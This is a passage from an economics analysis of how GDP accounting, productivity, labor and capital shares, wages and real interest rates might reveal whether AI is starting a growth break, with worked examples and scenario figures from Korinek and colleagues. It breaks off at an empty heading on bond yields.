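where $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ is investment, $G$ is government spending, $X$ is exports and $M$ is imports. Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion and GDP rises by $4 billion. The imports do not make the country poorer. Subtracting them cancels the part of the investment figure that workers abroad produced.

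The same example shows why building is a weak source of lasting growth. If the company builds one identical data center every year, it contributes $4 billion to the level of GDP each year and nothing to growth after the first year. To keep adding to growth, the company would have to build more every year.

Economists disagree about how much AI investment added to American growth in 2025, largely because some subtract imports and others don't. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information processing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of the year. Without them, annual growth would have been 0.1%. He cautioned that other spending would have partly taken their place, for instance because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. His calculation does not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman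 Sachs, accounts for imports, and in early 2026 he put the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 at "basically zero". Much of the spending added to output in Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make the chips.

The correct figure for 2025 is probably between the two, since construction, power equipment, installation and much of the software are domestic. In the third quarter of 2026, business spending on equipment, which is about 5% of GDP, grew at an annual rate of 21.8%. Before subtracting imports, it contributed about 1.1 percentage points to the 4.3% growth. If half of the additional equipment was imported, the contribution was about half a point. This rough estimate covers all equipment, not just AI hardware, and leaves out software and buildings.

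Imports seem to have absorbed some of the boom in spending. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that sales to private domestic buyers (consumer spending plus private fixed investment) grew 5.8%. These sales are almost 90% of GDP, so on their own they would have produced GDP growth of about 5%, more than the reported 4.3%.

The building boom also raises labor productivity, but its effect on the whole capital stock was small in the data available by March 2026. Capital input to private business grew 2.7% in 2025, about as fast as in the previous four years. Information processing equipment contributed only 0.3 percentage points to capital input growth in 2024, less than in 2023. The detailed figures for 2025 and 2026 should show a larger contribution.

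Researchers can separate the effect of using AI from the effect of building it by measuring TFP outside the industries that make computers, build data centers and sell AI. Nordhaus did much the same for earlier computers. If TFP rises among lawyers, insurers and wholesalers, the boom in data center construction is a poor explanation for the increase.

### How the J-curve hides a gain

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve to explain why a powerful technology can at first appear to make firms less productive. Firms that adopt it have to redesign their work, retrain people and build new systems. These are investments, but national accounts record few of them as output. The employees' hours still count as input, so measured productivity falls. Later these investments raise output, and because statisticians never recorded them as capital, they attribute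 the whole increase to productivity.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. In the first year, ten of them stop producing to work out how to use AI. In the second year, those ten return to production, and each of the 100 employees makes 5% more than before.

| Year | Measured output | Change | Output including the reorganization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
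| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 90 | −10% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 105 | +16.7% | 105 | +5% |
| 3 | 105 | 0% | 105 | 0% |

The measured figures omit the investment in the first year and overstate the gain in the second. An economist who saw only the second year's figures might conclude that AI had started a boom, when the company had made a one-time improvement of 5%. National data from a harvest phase could mislead in the same way.

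For a whole economy, when the unmeasured part is small, the relationship is approximately

$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_Z + s_N\, g_N - s_U\, g_U$$

where $g_Z$ is true TFP growth, $U$ is unmeasured investment and $N$ is the stock of improvements that this investment has built up. The weights $s_U$ and $s_N$ are the share of output that goes into such investment and the share of income that the stock earns. Early on, $U$ grows quickly and $N$ is small, so measured growth is too low. Once $U$ levels off, $N$ continues to grow for a while and measured growth is too high.

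Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting unmeasured intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software would put the level of TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. That gap had built up over decades. They inferred the size of the investment from the stock-market value of companies that own a lot of technology. Their estimate therefore depends on treating high market values as evidence of hidden capital, when they could partly reflect monopoly profits or investors' optimism.

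For the J-curve to hide one percentage point of growth now, unmeasured investment would have to rise by at least 1% of GDP during the year, or more than $300 billion. To hide a point every year for three years, unmeasured investment would have to reach 3% of GDP above its starting level, as if 3% of the country's workers and machines did nothing but prepare for AI. That is high but imaginable. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth in 2027 would be about four points above normal. Hiding that would require unmeasured investment to rise by well over $1 trillion in one year, which would be hard to miss in staffing and company accounts.

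The J-curve can thus explain why a moderate effect doesn't appear for a few years. But the theory can't be tested if low productivity counts as the investment phase and high productivity as the payoff, whatever the dates. A forecaster who relies on it should say when the investment phase will end. Imas thought the economy might still be on the descending part of the curve, while Brynjolfsson thought it had begun to climb. Productivity figures can't show which of them is right unless someone also measures how much work goes into reorganization.

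### How prices hide a gain

Even if firms finish reorganizing, the gain may barely register in real GDP. Statisticians can't add haircuts to computing directly, so they weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. A product that becomes very cheap can lose most of its weight. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that real GDP has grown so slowly and smoothly through several technological revolutions because this weighting makes it mainly reflect the goods whose production technology has changed least.

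Suppose people spend 10% of their budget on computing and 90% on haircuts. The quantity of computing doubles every year and the number of haircuts stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, each doubling halves spending on computing relative to spending on haircuts. Real output grows 5.3% in the first year, 2.7% in the second and 1.4% in the third. After ten years people have 1,024 times as much computing, but real output is only 11% higher, and it can never rise much further.

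This is only partly a measurement error. People with a thousand times as much computing don't value the last unit of it very highly, and the low price reflects that. Given the assumed elasticity, the 11% reasonably describes how much better off they are. If computing could replace haircuts more easily, its share of spending would rise and output would accelerate. Wentworth's argument is therefore the weak-link argument applied to consumers. It gives good reason to expect ordinary GDP growth while AI transforms some products, but much less reason once AI and robots can produce almost everything, since few unchanged products would then be left to dominate the total.

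Statisticians mismeasure output growth when they misjudge how prices have changed. For example, a chatbot subscription might stay at $20 a month while the chatbot becomes twice as useful. A price index that treats both versions as the same product would show no growth in output, while one that adjusts fully for quality would show that output had doubled. Similarly, a business might cut its price for a translation from $1,000 to $10 because AI now does the work. If statisticians treat the $10 translation as the same product at a lower price, they record no change in real output. If they treat it as a different product, they may record a fall, even though customers get the same translation.

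Revised software prices can noticeably change measured growth without new evidence that firms spent more on software, because a lower price means a larger real quantity for the same spending. In the 2026 data, a revision raised third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. The Rio Times reports that software led the revised investment figure, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. A separate estimate that adds up incomes instead of production showed similar growth, 4.4%, but this is a limited check because statisticians adjust it for inflation with the same GDP price index.

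GDP also misses the value people get from free services, because it omits consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month, and the average answer was $98.

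That is a large sum compared with what consumers paid for AI, but it is only about 0.3% of GDP. Spread over the two years since the release of ChatGPT, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Adding it to GDP is also not quite fair, because GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from refrigerators, antibiotics and everything else too. The surplus from AI would have to increase by more than $300 billion in a single year for GDP to understate growth by a full percentage point. Nordhaus's upper bound for unmeasured growth in consumers' information products was similarly small, at 0.25 percentage points a year after correcting his arithmetic.

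This problem should not affect most business uses of AI. If an insurer uses an underpriced or free AI system to process more claims with the same staff, the improvement appears in the insurer's own output. So mismeasurement could hide a moderate benefit to consumers much more easily than a general rise in firms' productivity.

### How much to infer from productivity

The productivity figures are good evidence about how large AI's effect is now. American productivity grew 2.1% over the last four quarters, so if AI were already adding two percentage points a year, growth without it would have been about 0.1%. That would be worse than the weak 2007–2019 average, with no obvious cause. The J-curve and unmeasured consumer benefits could reconcile an effect that large with the figures only if both were unusually large. The figures are easily consistent with AI adding 0.2 or 0.3 points, or nothing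 at all.

The same figures are much weaker evidence about the future, because they count against a forecast only to the extent that it predicts an effect by now. Even the effect of the extreme scenario would not be clearly visible before the 2027 figures.

High readings need more care than low ones because many things besides AI can cause them. Productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2% after revision, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but had fallen to 0.8% by the first quarter of 2026. Even a full year of 4% growth could have different causes. If TFP grew only 1%, most of the increase would come from equipment and a changing workforce, as one would expect while companies are building data centers. If TFP grew 3%, with the gain concentrated in industries that use AI heavily but don't sell it, weak hiring and the construction boom could not explain it. That would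 be strong evidence that AI had begun to change how the rest of the economy works.

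## Reading the capital share, wages and capital prices

Productivity can rise for many reasons, but if machines are taking over people's work, some income should also move from workers to the owners of capital. Nordhaus expected a rising capital share, faster wage growth and capital goods that quickly get cheaper relative to wages. Later models mostly support his prediction about the capital share, but the direction of wages and capital prices depends on how fast the economy can build new capital.

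### Why automation raises the capital share

Korinek and colleagues show how automation changes the division of income. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, however little the firm saves. By 2030, this lowers the labor share in their "substantial" scenario by about 4.1 percentage points, after allowing for new tasks that people do. But automated tasks also get cheaper, and because tasks are complements, a larger part of spending then goes to the tasks people still do, which raises the labor share by about 1.2 points. Capital also becomes scarcer and more expensive, which lowers the labor share by another 0.9 points. These approximate figures add up to a fall of 3.7 points, compared with 3.9 in the exact solution.

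If machines keep getting cheaper while few new tasks are automated, the gain for labor can be the largest of these effects. In Nordhaus's model, for example, if the elasticity of substitution is below one, the capital share falls as machines improve. So the prediction that the capital share will rise depends on AI continuing to take over tasks.

The size of the change in the labor share is a poor guide to growth. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but automates more of the work and creates no new tasks, while capital is slow to expand. GDP ends up 7.2% higher than without AI, slightly less than the substantial scenario's 8.3%, but the labor share falls to about 52%, twice the drop in that scenario. If AI instead only helps workers and never replaces them, and the substantial scenario's other values stay the same,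 the model's approximate equations give a GDP gain of about 5% and a fall in the labor share of only 0.3 points. A steady labor share is therefore weak evidence against a forecast that AI will mainly make workers more productive.

### A record-low labor share

The labor share of American nonfarm business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The other 47.0% went to nonlabor payments, which include profits, interest, depreciation, sales taxes and tariffs.

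Most of the decline in the US labor share came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960. A FRED index implies the share was about 56.3% at the end of 2019, so three quarters of the fall from the peak had happened almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, after a long period between 60% and 65%, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026).

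McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, lists workers' weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalization as long-running causes of the low share. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

### What else moves the labor share

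Firms with more market power can charge higher markups. Suppose a company sells its output for $100 and pays its workers $60. If it raises its prices by 5% and sells the same amount, the labor share falls from 60% to 57.1%, even though the company has bought no new machines. Profits did rise quickly in 2026. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output were 17.8% higher than a year earlier.

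Depreciation matters because computers and software wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings. In a hypothetical economy with output of 100, workers receive 60, depreciation takes 15 and owners keep 25. If firms switch to shorter-lived equipment, depreciation might rise to 18 and output to 103, while workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. The labor share of total output falls from 60% to 58.3%, but workers' share of output after depreciation is unchanged.

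The accounting treatment of software has a similar effect. Suppose a company has output of $100, pays $60 in wages and spends $5 on software. If statisticians treated the software as an expense, output would be $95 and the labor share 63%. National accounts instead treat software as investment, so output stays at $100 and the labor share is 60%. As software spending grows, this choice lowers the measured labor share even if nothing has changed for the workers.

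The income of the self-employed combines pay for their work with a return on their capital. The Bureau separates the two by assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If the owner of a small law firm makes $300,000 and employees working the same hours average $100,000, $200,000 of the owner's income counts as nonlabor income, even if it came from the owner's work.

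Housing distorts measures of the capital share for the whole economy, because GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their homes. Almost all of this imputed rent counts as capital income, so rising rents can increase the capital share without any automation. The nonfarm business series avoids most of this problem by leaving out owner-occupied housing.

These problems don't explain the whole decline. The economist Ernie Tedeschi prefers data on nonfinancial corporations, where the line between labor and capital is clearer. According to Traders Union's *Ernie Tedeschi*, adjusting for sector and depreciation generally raises the labor share and makes it flat or rising from 1973 to 2000. After 2000, the labor share falls in nonfinancial corporations too. The later decline therefore seems real, but it began two decades before AI could have caused it.

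The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks a narrower measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital anywhere along the supply chain. For example, of the $100 spent on a device, $40 might go to the manufacturer's workers, $20 to its owners and $40 to suppliers, who pay $10 to their workers and $30 to their owners. Owners receive $50 in total, so the device's network-adjusted capital share is 50%. At 100%, machines would make the product, its parts and the parts' materials without any paid labor.

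If machines were starting to build more machines on their own, this measure should rise in electronics. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly in that industry, and the highest value in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century. Higher profit margins would also have raised the measure, so the lack of a rise is modest evidence that the record capital share does not come from a self-sustaining machine economy.

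### How fast the labor share is falling

In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls four points in four years. Korinek and colleagues note that, by one well-known estimate, it fell only slightly more than that in the four decades after 1980. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index implies that the actual share fell 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which looks close to the scenario's average of one point a year.

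But in the substantial scenario, the labor share falls mostly at the end. If it falls in proportion to what AI adds to GDP, the scenario's growth figures imply declines of about 0.3 points in 2026, 0.6 in 2027, 1.1 in 2028 and 1.7 in 2029. The actual fall was therefore about three times as fast as the scenario implies for this stage. It was about as fast as in the extreme scenario, for which the same calculation gives a decline of nearly a full point in 2026.

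That match is not good evidence for the extreme scenario, because the model assumes the labor share would have stayed constant without AI. The share had already fallen by an average of 0.4 points a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continued, it accounts for all but about 0.4 points of the latest fall.

Revisions can be just as large. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the labor share in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then lowered it to 53.7%, and it is about 54.0% in the November index. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gave the first estimate for the second quarter as 52.9%. That became 52.8% and is now about 53.4%. Barr still used the 52.8% figure in a speech the Federal Reserve published a week after the last revision.

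The reason for the faster fall also points away from AI. The labor share rises when hourly pay rises, and falls when productivity or the price of output rises:

$$\text{change in labor share} \approx \text{pay growth} - \text{productivity growth} - \text{price growth}$$

The Bureau's figures for nonfarm business and the change in the share from FRED show which of the three was responsible. The last column is the percentage change in the share, so −1.6% means a fall of about 0.9 percentage points.

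| Year to the third quarter of | Hourly pay | Productivity | Output prices | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +4.2% | +2.7% | +2.7% | −1.2% |
| 2026 | +4.5% | +2.1% | +4.1% | −1.6% |

The labor share fell faster because prices rose faster, even though slower productivity growth and faster pay growth should have supported it. Much of the faster price growth came in the second quarter of 2026, when output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and nonlabor payments per unit of output rose at 13.2%.

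Wages often lag behind a burst of inflation. If that lag explains the fall in the labor share, pay should grow faster than prices and productivity combined in 2027, and the labor share should partly recover. If automation explains the fall, the labor share should keep falling after inflation slows, and productivity growth should account for more of the decline.

### Average wages

Wage growth has slowed so far, whereas Nordhaus expected it to speed up as a singularity approached. Real hourly compensation (pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices) grew 2.2% in 2024, 1.4% in 2025 and 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

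Short-term wage figures are unreliable. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab wrote that real hourly compensation had fallen in both of the first two quarters of 2026 while productivity grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised its first-quarter figure from a fall of 1.4%, at an annual rate, to a rise of 1.5%, and reduced the second-quarter fall to 1.9%.

Even accurate figures would be difficult to interpret, because models disagree about the direction of average wages. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, wages and the cost of using capital share the whole gain in TFP:

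$$0.6 \times \text{wage gain} + 0.4 \times \text{rise in the cost of capital} \approx \text{TFP gain}$$

The TFP gain in the substantial scenario is about 3%. If firms could get all the machines they wanted at the old cost, wages would rise by more than 5%. But in the scenario, extra demand raises the cost of using capital by 4.6%, so wages rise only about 2%. If the supply of capital responds a third as strongly, the cost rises by about 9%, so wages end up 1.6% lower than they would be without AI.

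In the extreme scenario, the same change in supply turns a 9.7% gain in the average wage by 2030 into a 9.2% loss, even though GDP is still 21% higher than without AI. Average wages could therefore fall during a growth break.

The effect could also reverse over time. Capital is hard to expand quickly, but people can keep building machines until the return on them falls back to normal. In this model, workers then receive all of the productivity gain. A forecaster who expects this sequence should predict weak wages first and strong wages later, and say roughly when the change will come.

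The gap between pay and productivity can widen without any shift of income from labor to capital. McGeever cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, that put productivity growth between 1980 and 2025 at more than 90% and hourly pay growth at only 33%. If those figures described the average pay of all workers and used the same prices for pay and output, the labor share would have fallen by about 30%, from Barr's postwar range of 60% to 65% to between 42% and 46%. It is now 53%, so part of the gap must have other causes, such as growing inequality among workers or the use of different price indexes.

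### Wages in jobs exposed to AI

Comparing wages in jobs AI can do with wages in jobs it can't removes some of this ambiguity. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would be without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 33.6% higher. Pay in the other occupations therefore rises about 51% relative to pay in cognitive ones, while the average wage rises only 9.7%.

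The cost of capital largely drops out of this comparison. Dividing the model's equation for one group's employment by the equation for the other's gives

$$\frac{w_N}{w_C} = \left(\frac{\ell_C}{h\,\ell_N}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

where $w_C$ and $\ell_C$ are the wage and employment of cognitive workers, and $w_N$ and $\ell_N$ are those of everyone else, all relative to their starting values. The fraction of cognitive work still left for people is $h$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Capital is missing from the equation because a change in its cost affects demand for both groups equally.

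Suppose that 60% of workers have cognitive jobs, AI takes over a fifth of cognitive work and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If nobody changes jobs, wages in other occupations rise 56% relative to cognitive wages. This difference falls to about 25% once half of the necessary job changes have happened, and to zero once all of them have. The wage difference is therefore largest while workers are slow to move, and it can disappear even if AI keeps doing that work.

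Wages can also adjust slowly. If firms hardly ever cut pay, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages are fully flexible, cognitive workers' pay falls 42% and only 2.6% of them are unemployed. A test based only on wages would miss most of the harm to these workers in the first case, so it should also include employment in the same occupations.

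In all of these cases, other workers gain relative to cognitive workers. Whether cognitive wages rise or fall in absolute terms is less certain. Korinek and colleagues asked American adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030, and ran the answers of 3,259 of them through the model. In the middle half of the results, cognitive wages were between 2% below and 7% above their path without AI, and other wages were between 1% and 22% above theirs.

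Other economists question whether exposed workers should lose even in relative terms. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Korinek and colleagues cite, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. If AI takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise and pays better, but if it takes over the expert tasks, the job becomes easier and pays less. An accountant whose software enters the receipts might earn more, while one whose software gives the tax advice might earn less. A measure of exposure that only counts how many tasks AI can do would group both accountants together, and their opposite changes in pay could cancel out.

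The evidence so far is inconclusive. An effect might appear first in starting wages in occupations exposed to AI. Korinek and colleagues call the evidence on those wages mixed, citing 2025 papers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard and by Azar and colleagues.

A crude comparison between sectors also shows no clear difference. Hourly compensation rose 4.4% in manufacturing in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and 4.5% in nonfarm business as a whole. But manufacturers employ many office workers, and tariffs also affect manufacturing wages, so this comparison could easily miss a small effect.

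A better study would follow the same workers over time and compare people with similar education and experience, since average pay in an occupation can rise just because its lowest-paid workers have lost their jobs. It would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, which affect hiring in technology and finance, and of immigration policy, which affects construction and farm work more than office work.

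### The price of capital

Nordhaus expected better technology to lower the price of capital goods relative to wages. None of the Stanford tracker's twelve indicators measures the price of capital goods.

The prediction that prices fall as AI spreads can fail when demand for AI is strongest. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a surge in orders for data centers can raise the prices of processors, memory and electricity until supply catches up.

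Korinek and colleagues model this effect through the annual cost of using capital rather than its purchase price. The figures below follow from their results for the extreme scenario in 2030 and are relative to the path without AI.

| Response of capital supply | Capital stock | Average wage | Cost of capital relative to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (elasticity 1) | +34% | −9% | +47% |
| Their main assumption (3) | +56% | +10% | +6% |
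| Strong (6) | +67% | +18% | −8% |
| Unlimited | +82% | +30% | −23% |

AI is equally capable in every row, and GDP rises by at least 21%. Nordhaus's prediction holds only if the supply of capital responds more strongly than the model normally assumes.

The Bureau's data allow a rough estimate of the cost of using capital in 2026. Nonlabor payments per unit of nonfarm business output rose 6.0% in the year to the third quarter, and output rose 2.3%, so total payments rose about 8.4%. If the capital stock grew 2.7%, as it did in 2025, payments per unit of capital rose about 5.6%. Hourly pay rose 4.5%, so capital became about 1% more expensive relative to labor. The same calculation for 2025 as a whole shows capital becoming about 1% cheaper relative to labor.

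The year-to-year change is better evidence of noise in the test than of AI's effects, because nonlabor payments include tariffs and unusually high profits. If a shortage of AI hardware were responsible, the cost should have risen most for computing equipment and power, but this estimate combines all kinds of capital, so it can't show whether that happened.

Prices of particular products would be more informative, but only if they are adjusted for quality. If a new AI processor costs 50% more than the old one and does twice as much work, the price of computation has fallen 25%. If a shortage doubles the price of memory chips and their quality is unchanged, the quality-adjusted price has also doubled. Both changes may affect the price of the same server.

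A price increase probably reflects higher demand if the quantity also rose, but a supply problem is more likely if the quantity fell. The surge in business spending on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with strong demand. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found that growth in electricity generation had risen slightly by July, though growth in total energy use was near its historical average.

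### The capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. Nordhaus predicted that it would rise, but it could plausibly rise at first and then fall. The reason follows from the definition of the capital share:

$$\frac{K}{Y} = \frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{return on capital, including depreciation}}$$

In Korinek and colleagues' starting economy, dividing the capital share of 40% by the return of 11.5% gives a ratio of about 3.5. By 2030, the extreme scenario raises the capital share to 54.8% and the return to about 13.3%, so the ratio rises to 4.1. The ratio also rises if the supply of capital responds weakly.

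This can't continue forever, because the capital share can't exceed 100%, while the return on capital has no limit. If machines did all the work and returned 40% a year, the ratio of capital to output would be 2.5. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects a similar sequence. Firms may accumulate certain kinds of capital before automation raises output much, but once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more.

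A rising ratio of capital input to business output could mean that a growth break is approaching or that firms have built unneeded data centers. A falling ratio could mean that machines have become extremely productive or that companies have stopped investing. The ratio barely changed in 2025 because both capital input and output grew about 2.7%.

### Information capital's share of the capital stock

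In models of AI-driven growth, computers and software generally make up a growing share of the capital stock, and this has been happening. By July 2026, information processing equipment's share of business equipment had returned to its early-2000s level, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Software and research together also made up a growing share of all business capital, continuing a long trend, and software had grown relative to research since the pandemic.

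Information equipment reached a similar share in the early 2000s, at the end of the dot-com boom, and explosive growth did not follow, which is a reason to be cautious about the current share. The share measures what firms have bought, so it rises as soon as they invest, whether or not the investment pays off.

Higher prices can also increase the share, because the Stanford tracker values capital at today's replacement cost. Suppose information equipment makes up $20 billion of a $100 billion stock. If a shortage raises its price by 25%, its share rises from 20% to 23.8%, even though no firm has installed another computer. Valuing capital this way avoids errors in adjusting for quality, but it can make a shortage look like growth.

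Because computers lose value quickly, a speculative boom should not raise the share for long. If information equipment loses 30% of its value each year and other equipment loses 10%, a share of 24% would fall to about 20% after one year if firms bought nothing new. A share that stays high for many years means firms keep replacing what they bought, which they are unlikely to do if it earns nothing. The income from the equipment would be more direct evidence, especially if it goes to firms that only use AI, since companies that sell AI hardware profit from the boom whether or not their customers do.

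### Ranking the series

The table starts with the series whose direction the models agree on most. No series does well in every column, so a forecaster should look for changes in several series that support the same explanation. For example, a falling labor share would be stronger evidence of automation if inflation were low, productivity were growing quickly and pay in exposed jobs were falling behind.

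| Series | Agreement on direction before a break | Other explanations | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | High: it rises | Many, including markups, inflation, taxes, depreciation, globalization and accounting rules | Moves as automation spreads, but revisions can change a quarter by half a point |
| Information capital's share | High: it rises | Few, mainly speculative investment and scarce hardware | Can move years before output |
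| Pay in exposed jobs relative to other jobs | Moderate: it usually falls | Several, including interest rates, immigration and changes in who is employed | Moves while AI displaces workers and fades as they find other jobs |
| Average wage | Low | Many, including inflation, bargaining power and the business cycle | May fall first and rise later |
| Cost of capital relative to wages | Low | Several, including tariffs, profits and shortages | May rise until supply catches up |
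| Capital-output ratio | Low | Few, mainly overbuilding and weak investment | May rise before a break and fall during it |

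## Reading interest rates and market prices

Wages, profits and output change only after firms start to use AI. Interest rates and share prices could change years earlier, because they depend on what investors expect. In February 2026, Citrini published a fictional memo from the future in which AI causes mass layoffs by 2028, and some people blamed it for a fall in the stock market. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. It may equally show how easily a vivid story influences them.

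Market prices could be stronger evidence than output data about a forecast whose effects come later, but only if investors can anticipate those effects.

### Growth, catastrophe and the real interest rate

Expected growth affects the real interest rate because people choose when to spend their money. Someone who saves today will probably be richer when they spend the savings, and extra money matters less to richer people. Economists often assume that the value of a little extra consumption is proportional to $C^{-\theta}$, where $C$ is how much the person already consumes. With $\theta = 1$, that value halves when consumption doubles. People adjust their saving until a little more consumption today is worth as much to them as the same money, with interest, after $T$ years:

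$$C_0^{-\theta} = e^{-\rho T}\,e^{rT}\,C_T^{-\theta}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and $C_0$ and $C_T$ are consumption today and after $T$ years. The exponent $\theta$ describes people's preferences and is unrelated to the capital share in Nordhaus's model. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, then $C_T = C_0 e^{gT}$, and the equation simplifies to

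$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example with $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Expected catastrophe also raises the interest rate, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less. If humanity has a chance $\delta$ of dying out each year, savers discount the future by that much more, and the rule becomes $r = \rho + \delta + \theta g$. A 1% annual risk of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the rate. Expecting either the best or the worst outcomes of AI should raise interest rates, which is unusual among prices.

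### What a possible transformation does to the rate

Nobody is certain about future growth, and the rate doesn't simply follow the average of what people expect. Suppose $\rho = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, and investors see a 20% chance that consumption will grow 10% a year for ten years and an 80% chance that it will grow 2%. Average growth is 3.6%, which is 1.6 points more than 2%. But the price of a bond that pays one unit in ten years is the average of what that unit is worth in each case:

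$$P = 0.2\,e^{-1.0} + 0.8\,e^{-0.2} \approx 0.729, \qquad r = -\frac{\ln P}{10} \approx 3.2\%$$

The chance of fast growth raises the rate by only about 1.2 points. The bond is worth most if growth is slow, because people need the money more then, so the slow case, which has an 80% probability, gets more than 80% of the weight in the price.

The same reasoning limits how much any belief can raise the rate. The bond can't be worth less than zero, however fast growth is in the fast case, so a 20% chance of transformation can't lower its price by more than 20%. That adds at most 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year rate ($-\ln 0.8$ divided by 10). A 20% chance of extinction within the ten years adds the same amount. The table gives the maximum for other cases, assuming nothing else changes.

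| Chance of transformation or extinction before the bond is due | Most it can add to the 10-year rate | Most it can add to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard transformative AI as nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they regard it as unlikely.

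### Whether interest rates follow growth in practice

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, in a post called *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the available information. They pointed out that real interest rates over 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

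The argument depends on interest rates following expected growth in practice as well as in theory. Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but most of them estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a poor guide when inflation is changing quickly. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts for up to 89 countries in the November 2023 version of their paper. Where forecasters expected annual growth to be one percentage point higher over the next ten years, the real rate on these bonds was about 0.6 points higher. When forecasters changed their growth expectations by one point, real rates moved in the same direction by about 0.5 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1.

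Changes in growth expectations explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates, so other things matter much more in normal times. Chow and colleagues reply that 30% growth would be a large enough change to outweigh everything else. Their data can't confirm this, because they left out any case in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The estimates therefore come from changes far smaller than the one they want to detect.

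They also compared real rates with later growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. This is weaker evidence than the number of points on their charts suggests, because the periods overlap and both series change slowly. The same relationship would imply American growth of 2.6% a year over the decade following the end of 2022, when the ten-year real rate was 1.6%, though they warn against taking that figure seriously.

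The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner comes from individuals. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Nobody has comparable data on the fear of human extinction.

The current version of Chow and colleagues' paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (June 2026), still finds that real rates are higher where expected and actual growth are higher, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, last revised July 2026).

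Even if past growth raised interest rates, growth from AI might not. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." Chow and colleagues themselves describe two cases in which very fast growth would leave rates unchanged. If AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, such as treatments for aging, extra money stays valuable even to people who are already rich. And if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that raises everyone's consumption equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

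### Bond yields around AI releases

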